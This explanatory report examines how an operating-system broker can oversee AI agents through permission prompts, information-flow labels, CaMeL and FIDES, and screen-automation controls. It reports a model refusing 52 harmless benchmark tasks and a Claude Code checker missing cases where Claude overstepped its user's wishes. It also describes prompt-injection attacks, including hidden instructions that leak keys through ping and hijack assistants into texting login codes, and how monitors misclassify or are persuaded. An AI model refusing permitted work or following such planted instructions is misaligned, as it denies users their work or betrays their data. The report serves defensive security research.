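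Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a replacement for permission prompts in March. In auto mode, a second model checks potentially risky actions in place of the user. It outperformed the testers in the experiment, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands. In earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. It might not outperform someone who reads every command closely.

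### Who writes the text of a prompt

A prompt can mislead even an attentive user if the agent writes it. If the stranger's message has hijacked the assistant, the assistant could ask "Confirm the pickup time with Ana?" while trying to text the login codes, and the user would reasonably agree. A provider that wants more data could describe a request for the whole message history as a way to improve results. An agent that has misunderstood its task may describe its mistake as if it were correct.

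Anthropic designed auto mode to avoid a similar problem. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these could persuade it to approve something dangerous. According to Anthropic, the checker did worse in tests when it also saw the explanations and the tools' results. Users who rely on an agent's description of its own request can be persuaded in the same way.

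A broker can avoid this by writing the prompt from the request itself. Before sending a text, it can show the actual number, whether that number is in the user's contacts, and the full message. It must then send exactly what it showed, so that the agent can't change the text after the user approves it. If the agent wants to give a reason, the broker can show it separately and label it as the agent's words.

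iOS already did much of this for apps in 2012. When an app composed a text message, the system showed the user an editable preview and sent the message only after the user pressed a button. *How to Ask For Permission* calls this a review screen and suggests another for calendar events.

A broker can more easily show the user exactly what a structured action will do than what a shell command will do. A harmless-looking command can run a script that does damage, so the broker would have to examine the script too. A web address can carry private data in a form that people can't read. Even an accurate prompt doesn't help a user who doesn't read it. The testers in the 2026 experiment saw the dangerous command itself, and about 86% approved it.

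### User-driven access control

Tapping a camera button already shows that the user wants to take a picture, so a dialog asking whether the app may use the camera adds little. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed letting the tap itself grant access. Their design extends the powerbox from files to resources such as the camera, location and text messages.

An app reserves a space on its screen, and a trusted part of the operating system draws a button there, which the researchers call an access control gadget. The app can't press the button or change how it looks. The button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't make it appear under a finger that is about to tap something else. The system also accepts only input from physical devices, such as a touchscreen or keyboard.

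The kind of button determines how long the access lasts. If the user taps a camera button, the system takes one picture and gives it to the app, which never controls the camera. If the user starts navigation, the app can get the phone's location until the user stops navigation or closes the app. Key combinations and spoken commands can also grant access. The system might recognise "take a picture" and give the photo to the app in use.

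The researchers examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 could work this way, because they needed private resources only in direct response to something the user did. If apps could also schedule access and display some data without being able to read it, 95 could do without permanent access. The design also matched what people expected. In a survey of 186 people, most thought that an app should not be able to use their location, camera or text messaging until they pressed the relevant button.

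Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, in *Overhaul*, later adapted access control based on user input for traditional desktop systems. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that resources which apps use mostly in response to the user's actions may not need a separate dialog. It recommends separate authorisation for background use.

Much of an agent's work is closer to background use, because the user makes one request and the agent then takes several steps alone. Gestures can still grant permission at the beginning and end of an errand, as when the user taps Ana's name and later presses a send button that the broker draws for one text. The steps in between have no natural gesture. The broker must also distinguish the user's taps from taps an agent simulates, or the agent could grant itself access.

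An app can also trick people into making a gesture. Roesner and colleagues describe a tic-tac-toe game whose circles are really buttons that grant access to the player's location. Their design also does not address what an app does with data once it has it.

### Which decisions suit a prompt

*How to Ask For Permission* ranks the ways a phone can grant permissions to apps. If an action is easy to undo or merely annoying, the system should allow it and show which app was responsible. If the user starts the action or can edit it, the system should draw its own button, list of choices or review screen. Dialogs come next. Installation warnings are a last resort, for actions that may be needed when the user can't approve them, such as deleting messages from a stolen phone.

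Of 83 smartphone permissions, the researchers would have granted 55% automatically, used the system's own controls for 23%, shown a dialog for 16% and warned users at installation for 6%. In 20 popular iPhone apps, this would have meant an average of one dialog for every four apps.

Some agent requests also need to be refused outright, which this scheme doesn't do. In Claude Code's auto mode, the checking model is supposed to never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A fixed rule suits an action that is rarely legitimate and can't be undone, because a prompt would rely on the user noticing one bad request among many good ones. Fixed rules also suit questions that users can't answer, such as how many messages a search should return.

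A prompt works better when the answer depends on what the user wants and the relevant facts fit on the screen. Only the user may know that an unfamiliar number belongs to Ana's husband. For the flight errand and a few possible additions, a broker could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search Ana's messages from the past week | The user taps her name | The user knows who sent the flight number |
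| Return no more than three messages | Fixed rule | The user can't tell how many the search needs |
| Add a private calendar event | Automatic, with an undo button | It is easy to reverse |
| Text Ana about the pickup | Review screen | The user can check and edit the message |
| Text a number outside the user's contacts | Dialog showing the number and message | It is rare, and the user may know whose number it is |
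| Send a login code to anyone | Fixed refusal | It is rarely legitimate and can't be undone |

Fixed rules will sometimes block a reasonable request, such as sending a login code to a spouse, but the user can still do that without the agent. The broker should also apply the same rules and prompts to every agent. Otherwise, a platform owner could make competitors' agents tedious to use, a kind of friction that EU rules prohibit. To stop agents from sending login codes, the broker must still recognise a code after the agent has read it and put it into a new message.

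## How can a broker keep track of data after an agent has read it?

A broker can label each piece of data with who may read it and whether an attacker could have written it. It copies the labels to anything the agent produces from that data and checks them before each action. This method, called information-flow control, can block a text message that contains a login code even if the agent has permission to read codes and send texts. Language models make this difficult because anything a model writes may depend on anything it has read. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. In tests, they stopped all or nearly all attacks, but agents completed fewer tasks. A broker can use these methods fully only if agent providers design their agents to support them.

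### Two reasonable permissions and one leak

Suppose the user also asks the assistant, as part of the flight errand, to text Ana about the pickup. The assistant now has a good reason to both read messages and send texts. If both permissions are broad, the broker would allow both requests the stranger needs to steal a login code, because each falls within a permission. Narrow capabilities would prevent this theft, but some tasks need broad access to both reading and sending.

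*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes access control as a gate that gives only a yes or no. If an agent needs a secret key to upload a program to a server, the gate can give the agent the key, but it can't ensure that the key goes only to that server.

Attackers have used this gap against real agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code in which a code file contained hidden instructions to read secret keys from a settings file, put them in an address, and run `ping` on it. `ping` is a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. To find the address, the computer sent a lookup request containing the keys, which reached the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but not before `ping`. The paper analyses eleven attacks on agents and finds a failure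 to control information flow in every one.

A list of permitted websites has the same weakness. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a public web page is usually harmless, but not if the address contains confidential data. A fixed list is therefore insecure if it includes the site and too strict if it leaves it out.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data. The label on a text from Ana would list Ana and the user, and the label on a login code would list the user and the bank that sent it. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, meaning that an attacker could not have written or altered it. The user's request is trusted, but a text from a stranger is not. A text from Ana is also untrusted, because she might forward something hostile.

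Anything made from two pieces of data gets a combined label. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both pieces are. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two. With *i* for integrity and *R* for the set of readers, the rule is:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

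Here i₁ ⊔ i₂ is trusted if both are trusted, and untrusted otherwise. The operation ⊔, called a join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both originals. A lattice is a set of labels in which every pair has a join and a meet, which is the most restrictive label that is no more restrictive than either original. Dorothy Denning applied lattices to information flow in 1976. Two labels in a lattice can differ without either being stricter. For example, a secret that the user wrote and a public web page are restricted in different ways. The final label doesn't depend on the order in which an agent reads things.

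Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use these labels in two checks:

- An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision to take it and the inputs are trusted.
- An agent may send data only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

The check on recipients limits the damage from a hijack but doesn't prevent one. The stranger couldn't receive the login code, but might still make the assistant send Ana a silly message about her own flight. The check on actions stops that message.

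### Noninterference and weaker guarantees

The strictest goal of information-flow control is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that changing secret data never changes anything an outsider can observe. Let d₁ and d₂ be the contents of two phones, and let d₁ ≈ d₂ mean that an outsider can't tell them apart. A system P satisfies noninterference if P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂) whenever d₁ ≈ d₂. If the phones differed only in their login codes, the assistant would have to send the same texts and make the same searches in the same order on both.

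This rules out indirect leaks as well as copying. Suppose the user asks an assistant to text Ana "call me" if a medical result is bad. The text contains no medical data, but Ana could learn the result from receiving it. Researchers call this an implicit flow, and direct copying an explicit flow.

Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after an agent had read something secret. FIDES instead guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that the agent's actions can't copy secrets to where an outsider can see them. The agent's choice of actions may still give hints about those secrets.

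Operating systems have used labels like these before. Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, research systems from the mid-2000s, labelled running programs and used the labels to restrict where those programs could send information. TaintDroid tracked private data through Android apps as they ran and, according to Costa and colleagues, made the same compromise of settling for explicit secrecy.

### Why labels spread

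TaintDroid could follow data because an ordinary program moves it in visible steps, such as copying a phone number from one variable to another. A language model has no such steps because it mixes everything in its prompt to produce each word. *Systems Security Foundations* concludes that the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the restrictions of all its inputs. Searching the output for copied text could miss a code that the model had spelled out in words. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that untrusted data can also do harm by influencing an action without appearing in it.

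The label on the assistant's conversation is therefore the join of the labels on everything in it, and it can only become stricter. This prevents the theft, but it also blocks the errand. If a search for "flight" returns Ana's text and the stranger's, only the user may read both, so the assistant can no longer text Ana, even to write "see you soon". It can't add the calendar event either, because the conversation is now untrusted.

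Some researchers try to determine which inputs influenced a model's answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the influential messages, generates the answer again from only those messages, and gives the new answer a less restrictive label. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that running a model several times like this slows agents considerably. Another model could instead judge what influenced the answer, but it can be wrong.

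The usual remedy is to make deliberate exceptions. Declassification adds permitted readers, for example to let a flight-tracking service receive a flight number from a private message. Endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted, perhaps after the user has checked it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an emailed to-do list with ten items. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without further approval. Otherwise the user has to approve each one separately. Whether endorsement is safe here depends on the user noticing anything hostile in the email beforehand.

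Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of their system. They prefer to ask about each disclosure, because whether it is appropriate to share something private often depends on the situation. A common compromise, robust declassification, lets an agent send data to a new reader only if the decision to send it is trusted. The user can then have the assistant share a private document with a colleague, but a hostile message can't make the assistant share it.

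The type of the data can also justify an exception. A yes or no extracted from an untrusted email can't contain an instruction to text someone a code, although an attacker could still flip the answer. FIDES can record a value's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.

### CaMeL: a plan written before reading

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into a privileged model and a quarantined model. Only the privileged model has tools, and only the quarantined model reads untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which adds labels to this arrangement. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains the steps clearly.

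The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the flight errand, the program might look like this:

```
texts = search_messages("flight", sender="Ana")
flight = quarantined_model("Find the flight number", texts)
arrival = look_up_flight(flight)
add_event("Ana arrives", arrival)
send_text(to="Ana", body=arrival)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It gives Ana's texts to the quarantined model and stores the answer, which the privileged model never sees, in the variable `flight`. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they work as labels. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on the tool's name, the inputs and their tags.

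A hostile message can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finishes writing the program before any message arrives. But the message can corrupt the values the program uses, so CaMeL also needs the tags. Dongol shows this with computer-checked proofs about an agent that replies to an email. Without tags, an injected instruction made the quarantined model quote private notes in the reply, which the program then sent. With tags, the policy blocked the send call whatever the quarantined model did, which amounts to noninterference for that program. The proof doesn't extend to every program, and one that chose its steps based on private data still leaked.

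Policies can also restrict who receives data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a policy that stops an agent from emailing a confidential document to someone who isn't allowed to read it, even if the address came from a hostile message.

CaMeL's main weakness is that it has to plan without seeing the data. If Ana's text reads "details in my email", the program above has no step for searching email. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as error handling make it hard to prove where data can go, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

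### FIDES: a planner that can look

FIDES lets the planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation. It shows the model any field that wouldn't make the conversation's label stricter. It stores the other fields in variables and shows the model only the variables' names, so the model might see that a message came from Ana but not what she wrote.

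The planner can then pass the variable to a tool without opening it. It can also query a quarantined model about the contents and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no. If neither is enough, it can open the variable, and the conversation takes on the label of the contents. This lets FIDES do tasks that depend on what a message contains, but the agent may be able to do much less afterwards.

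Before each tool call, FIDES checks the conversation's label and the label of each input. A policy for sending messages might require that the decision to send and the recipient both be trusted, but allow the body to come from a web search. Such a rule would have stopped Ji and colleagues' front-door attack on CaMeL, which relied on an altered ID in a message. It would also have refused the homeowner's genuine request, because that ID came from a message too.

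### AgentDojo and the results for FIDES

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and Slack apps. It has 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation, and a set of attack goals, such as sending someone a malicious link. Costa and colleagues count 36 of these goals. The benchmark pairs each user task with each attack goal from the same set of apps, and plants the attacker's instructions in data that the agent's tools return. Programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

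Costa and colleagues used an attack written with knowledge of the agent's tools. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The task columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One label for the conversation, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
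| FIDES without checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The conversation-wide label stopped every attack but prevented most Slack tasks. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the label on average, and 16 points more with o1, a model better at reasoning. FIDES did worse than the label on travel tasks, where the policies allowed many tools to run in an untrusted conversation and GPT-4o often handled variables badly.

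Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

The zeros need qualification. The researchers excluded some cases that AgentDojo counted as attacks, including ones that altered text without changing the agent's actions. A user who received a falsified summary might still consider that an attack. They also marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A broker on a real phone has no such list, so the results show only that the checks work when the labels are right.

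Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for speed, and they describe its overhead without giving figures. Each question to the quarantined model adds a turn, which takes more time and tokens.

### Results for CaMeL with newer models

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on recent models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar. They configured no policies, so the results measure the benefit of planning before reading, not of checking labels. Each cell in the table below gives the result without CaMeL, then the result with CaMeL on every agent.

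| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 91.1% → 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0.0% | 27.8% → 13.4% |

The task figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks, because the model refused the other 52 even though they were harmless. The researchers suspect the model associated the benchmark with attacks.

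CaMeL reduces task completion less for more capable models, which are better at writing a complete program in advance. With CaMeL, GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks, while Fable 5's completion rate fell by about 7 percentage points. In a second test, on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 13.4 percentage points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The better models also resist these attacks unaided, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't make CaMeL unnecessary, since the benchmark may lack the attacks that would work. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

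### Labels lost between agents

All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in this test crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. An attacker had put an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator's planning model never received this instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planning model added a step to email the applicants' data to the attacker.

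Untrusted data can become trusted by passing between agents, which the researchers call boundary laundering. They prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can request, it can happen in any group of CaMeL agents that call one another and have a tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate fields for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags.

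Multi-CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero for all five models. Task completion was 7 points lower than with ordinary CaMeL for GPT-5.5, and no lower for Fable 5 on the tasks it accepted. The proof covers agents arranged in a hierarchy. Competing assistants on a phone might instead exchange messages as equals or through shared files, which Peters-Gill and colleagues leave to future work.

### Using labels to reduce approvals

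Comparisons like these may understate the value of labels. Kolluri and colleagues point out that an agent with no other defence usually has to ask the user before every consequential action, but benchmarks score it as if the user had already approved everything. They measured how many tasks agents could finish without asking for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way, while FIDES finished 50.1%.

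Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but gives the planner the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that won't violate the policies. The planner has to justify opening a variable, and can ask the user to endorse the contents. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals in total for the tasks it completed, averaged over five runs of the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%.

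On WASP, a test with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attackers diverted the undefended agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks in about as many turns. However, the harmless tasks only involved commenting or upvoting, so Prudentia never had to open untrusted text. On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues also assume that people reject any harmful action they are asked about. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that this assumption is optimistic, although fewer prompts might make people more careful.

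Flowsh comes closest to an operating system broker. Kim and colleagues built it for agents that use the shell, where it is hard to predict what a command will do. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, records which files and network data it reads, and combines their labels. It holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command ends, then either applies them, if the policy allows, or asks the user to approve them all at once. Network requests can't be undone, so Flowsh checks each one before it is sent. It also stores labels with the files, so a secret copied into a new file is still labeled secret in later sessions.

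Flowsh reduced approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office-type tasks and 22.5 on a benchmark of command-line work, compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval of every action it could not guarantee to be safe. It also completed fewer tasks, by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. When Flowsh ran without approvals, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the attacker could dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. That is a harder test than a fixed piece of hostile text, though 19 cases is a small number.

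Labels can also help when nobody has hijacked the agent. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied people who trick an assistant into revealing someone else's secrets. One trick is to share a document with a blank section for the assistant to fill in, so that the disclosure looks like ordinary collaboration. Their defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and, outside the assistant's model, checks every attempt to write or share. It cut the leak rate for this trick from 52.2% to 0.5%. Assistants with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. FlowSeal uses a separate model to judge whether a text reveals a protected record, and that model can make mistakes. The researchers did not design FlowSeal to stop prompt injection.

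### The flight errand with labels

Suppose the assistant has broad permission to search messages and send texts, and the broker hides untrusted data in variables as FIDES does. The assistant can add an event or send a text only if the conversation is trusted and every recipient is permitted to read the data. The broker treats the sender and the user as the permitted readers of each message. In the last three rows, the planner opens the stranger's message and obeys it.

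| Step | Data involved | Label of the conversation | Broker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | None needed |
| Search messages for "flight" | Ana's text: untrusted, for the user and Ana. Stranger's text: untrusted, for the user and the stranger | Unchanged; the planner sees only senders and variable names | Allow |
| Have a quarantined model find the flight number in Ana's text | Flight number: untrusted, for the user and Ana | Unchanged | Allow |
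| Send the flight number to the tracking service | The service is not a permitted reader | Unchanged | Allow, under a declassification rule for flight numbers |
| Add the arrival to the user's private calendar | Arrival time: untrusted, for the user and Ana | Unchanged | Allow |
| Text the arrival time to Ana | The same arrival time | Unchanged | Allow, since Ana is a permitted reader |
| Open the stranger's text | Untrusted, for the user and the stranger | Untrusted, for the user and the stranger | Allow |
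| Search for login codes | Code: untrusted, for the user and the bank | Unchanged; the code stays in a variable | Allow |
| Text the code to the stranger | The stranger is not a permitted reader | Untrusted | **Refuse** |

The last request fails both checks. The conversation that produced it is untrusted, and the stranger is not a permitted reader of the code. Opening the variable first wouldn't help the hijacked planner, because the conversation would then take on the code's label. Only the user may read both the stranger's text and the code, so the broker would refuse to send the stranger anything the planner wrote next. The broker relies on the label and doesn't have to recognise the code, so this would work even if the planner had disguised the code as a poem.

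The drawback of this refusal is that once the planner has opened the stranger's text, it also can't text Ana without the user's approval or a new conversation. The declassification rule should accept only a short value in the form of a flight number from a trusted conversation, so that the tracking service can't receive a whole message. The broker must also be able to trust the sender's name, or the stranger could pose as Ana.

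### What a broker needs from agent providers

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the planning model and the software around it are on the user's side, and that attackers can't see what the model receives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead treats the model as untrusted and includes the labels, and the software that updates and checks them, among the parts that security depends on. With competing assistants, much of that software may run on the provider's servers, where the broker can't observe it.

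Without help from the provider, the broker can treat the provider as a single reader and keep one label for it, the join of the labels on everything it has received. After the assistant had read both Ana's text and the stranger's, the broker would have to refuse or question every text the assistant tried to send. The provider could promise to start each task with an empty memory, but the broker couldn't verify this from the phone. If the broker didn't rely on that promise, the restrictions would accumulate for as long as the user kept the assistant.

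If the provider cooperates, the broker can keep the variables on the phone and give the provider's model only their names. The model must then be able to plan with names, as in FIDES, and the quarantined model must run on the phone or on a server the user trusts. Costa, Peters-Gill and their colleagues used the same large model for planning and reading, so their results don't show how well a model small enough for a phone would read the data. This arrangement would also limit what the provider can collect. Labels could list the provider as a possible reader, and the broker would release a message's text to the provider only if the message's label listed it.

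Providers also have to keep instructions and data apart when their agents communicate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) emphasises that restrictions must stay in force as data moves between tasks, interfaces and agents. A broker that relays requests between assistants could enforce something like multi-CaMeL's two fields. The broker can't verify labels assigned on a provider's servers, so it should treat data returned from those servers as untrusted and keep the restrictions on whatever it sent. The same applies to an assistant's long-term memory, where a summary of a hostile message could reappear weeks later looking like the assistant's own notes. *AgentKernel* proposes that the operating system label such memories too.

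App developers would have to do most of the work of assigning the first labels. Labelling whole tools, as Ji and colleagues' SEAgent does, takes less work, but Ana's text and the stranger's come from the same messaging app and would get the same label. Costa and colleagues inferred the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, and acknowledge that it may have been shared more widely. A label that allows too many readers is more dangerous than one that allows too few, because if an app marks a private document as public, the broker will let any agent send it to anyone.

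## What can a broker control when an agent works through the screen?

When an agent works through the screen, a broker can limit which apps it opens and what it sees, and can end the session, but it can't easily tell what a particular tap will do. In screen automation, an agent reads an app's screen and imitates taps and typing, so it works even with apps that offer no structured actions. In Google's current products, the agent itself decides when to pause before a payment or a message, and a hijacked agent might not pause. In a November 2026 test, defences that blocked nearly all of an older set of hostile pop-ups failed against new attack pages about 92% of the time.

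### From a named action to a tap

Suppose the assistant in the flight errand is about to text Ana about the pickup. If it uses a structured action, the broker receives a request to send a message, with Ana's number and the text in separate fields. The broker can look up the number, check the labels on the text and show the user exactly what it will send.

Through the screen, the assistant carries out the same request by opening the messaging app, tapping a conversation, typing the text, and tapping a point near the bottom of the screen to send it. The broker has the location of each tap and access to the same screenshot as the assistant, but the last tap doesn't name a recipient. To identify the recipient, the broker would have to interpret the screen, and hostile content could fool it as easily as it fools the assistant. The broker also loses the typed parameters that let it require an event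 to have no guests or a query to contain only a few digits.

A screenshot also mixes the app's own buttons with text that strangers wrote. This undermines information-flow control, because its label has to combine the restrictions on everything visible in the screenshot. A list of conversations might show the first words of Ana's message, the stranger's message and a bank's login code. Once the assistant has seen that list, the broker has to treat anything the assistant types as possibly containing the code.

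Google offers developers a model for building agents that work through the screen. According to Google's *Computer use*, each action comes with a field explaining the model's reasoning. A broker might use this explanation to work out that a tap is meant to send Ana a text. But the model writes the explanation, so a hijacked agent could give a false one, just as it could in a permission prompt.

### Android's Computer Control

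Android's screen automation system, Computer Control, keeps the agent away from the user's own screen. Google's *Android Computer Control* explains that it works only with assistants that come with the phone, because it requires a privileged permission. An assistant requests a session and names up to six apps, which it will use one after another. Android then shows the user a dialog asking whether the assistant may automate those apps. If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant can open them there, take screenshots, and send simulated taps, swipes and text. Android allows one session at a time.

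For the flight errand, limiting the session to the messaging, flight-tracking and calendar apps would keep the assistant out of the user's banking app. Google doesn't describe a way to restrict what the assistant sees or does within an app. The apps run with their existing data, so the messaging app would open with the user's whole message history. An assistant looking for Ana's flight number could open the stranger's conversation and reply.

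Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes further controls in Gemini itself. The feature, which handles tasks such as booking rides and ordering food, is in beta on a few Pixel and Samsung phones in the US and Korea. Gemini may ask the user to take over to enter a password or payment details, sign in, or complete a purchase. It is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. The user can watch the virtual display, take control or stop the task, and can set the permission to "always allow", "ask every time" or "do not allow".

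Google warns that these safeguards can fail and that hidden instructions could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation. It tells users that monitoring the task is the most important protection and that they are responsible for what Gemini does. This advice conflicts with the feature's purpose. Google's announcement, *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), promised that Gemini would work in the background, "leaving you free to keep using your phone".

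Screenshots can expose more data than the task requires. According to text 9to5Google found in a test version of Google's app, trained reviewers look at screenshots if the user leaves the Keep Activity setting on.

Android could enforce some of Gemini's pauses itself. It generates the simulated taps, so it can tell them apart from the user's own. If an app marked its payment button as sensitive, Android could ignore simulated taps on it and wait for the user. It could also black out password fields before the assistant receives a screenshot. These measures would work against a hijacked agent because they don't depend on anyone interpreting the screen correctly, but app developers would have to mark the right buttons and fields.

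### Accessibility services

Android's accessibility service is an older way for an agent to work through the screen. It exists so that screen readers and similar tools can help people with disabilities. An app with this access can read the text and buttons in other apps through the accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on the screen, and can press those buttons for the user.

An accessibility tree gives an agent more reliable information than a screenshot, since it identifies a button as a button. But an accessibility service works on the user's real screen, in whatever app is open, and its access doesn't end with the task. The user grants access once in the settings, and it then covers nearly everything they do on the phone. Banking malware has exploited this for years to read login codes and approve transfers. Removing the access would harm the people who depend on it,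 so a platform owner needs some way to distinguish a screen reader from an agent. Apple split the Mac's old permission into one for assistive technology and one for automation in an attempt to do this.

### Agents that operate a Mac or PC

On 19 November 2026, Google gave Gemini's Mac app the ability to operate other apps, initially for paying subscribers in the US. Gemini works in a background window and can carry out dozens of steps, moving data between websites and Mac programs, according to Deutscher's *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* (2026). Google promised in its announcement, Friedman's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (2026), that users can choose which apps Gemini may access, watch each step, pause it and "approve key actions before they happen".

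*AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) summarises warnings from Google's documentation for Gemini's Mac control feature. Gemini can read login codes visible in messaging and other apps. Hostile instructions in one app can trigger actions in another app that Gemini has permission to use. Code editors are especially risky because Gemini could run commands or change files through them. If the user chooses "always allow" for an app, the permission also covers later tasks. Gemini backs up files it changes, but the backups expire within 24 hours or when the user enters a new prompt.

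These warnings describe the login-code theft from the flight example almost exactly. If Gemini may use both the messaging app and a browser, a hostile web page could contain instructions to look up a login code and type it into a form. Limiting Gemini to certain apps prevents this only if the task doesn't need both apps.

Other agents leave even more control to their own software. OpenWork, which makes an agent for organisations, requires the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions on the Mac and then shows no further approval prompts. The user can take over or stop the agent, but a new message can start another task without a new request for access. OpenWork says it captures only the window the agent is using, but the Screen Recording permission is broader, so this limit depends on OpenWork's software.

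Deutscher notes that Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can also continue tasks on a cloud virtual machine while the user's computer is offline. A broker on the Mac can't control what happens on that virtual machine. On Windows, the agent workspace provides separation similar to that of Android's virtual display, but only for agents that run inside it.

The table compares Google's two products with what a broker could enforce without having to trust the agent.

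| Control | Gemini on Android | Gemini on a Mac | What a broker could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which apps | Android limits each session to the apps the user approved | The user chooses in Gemini; macOS 27.3 can also limit which apps an automation tool controls | A list of apps for each task |
| What the agent sees | The virtual display | Gemini works in a background window | A display with no other windows or notifications |
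| Pause before a payment or message | Gemini decides | Gemini decides | A real tap on any button the app has marked |
| Passwords and codes | Gemini may ask the user to enter them | Gemini can read codes that are visible | Blacked-out fields in screenshots |
| Stopping | Stop button in Gemini's chat and notification | Pause control in Gemini | A button the system draws, which ends the session |

### Hostile content on the screen

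An attacker who wants to hijack an agent through the screen has to put something where the agent will look. On the web, an attacker who controls a page can hide text in its code. On Android, app isolation largely prevents outsiders from doing this to another company's app, according to *MobileProbe* (2026), so attackers use the places where an app shows other people's content, which might include reviews, comments and messages.

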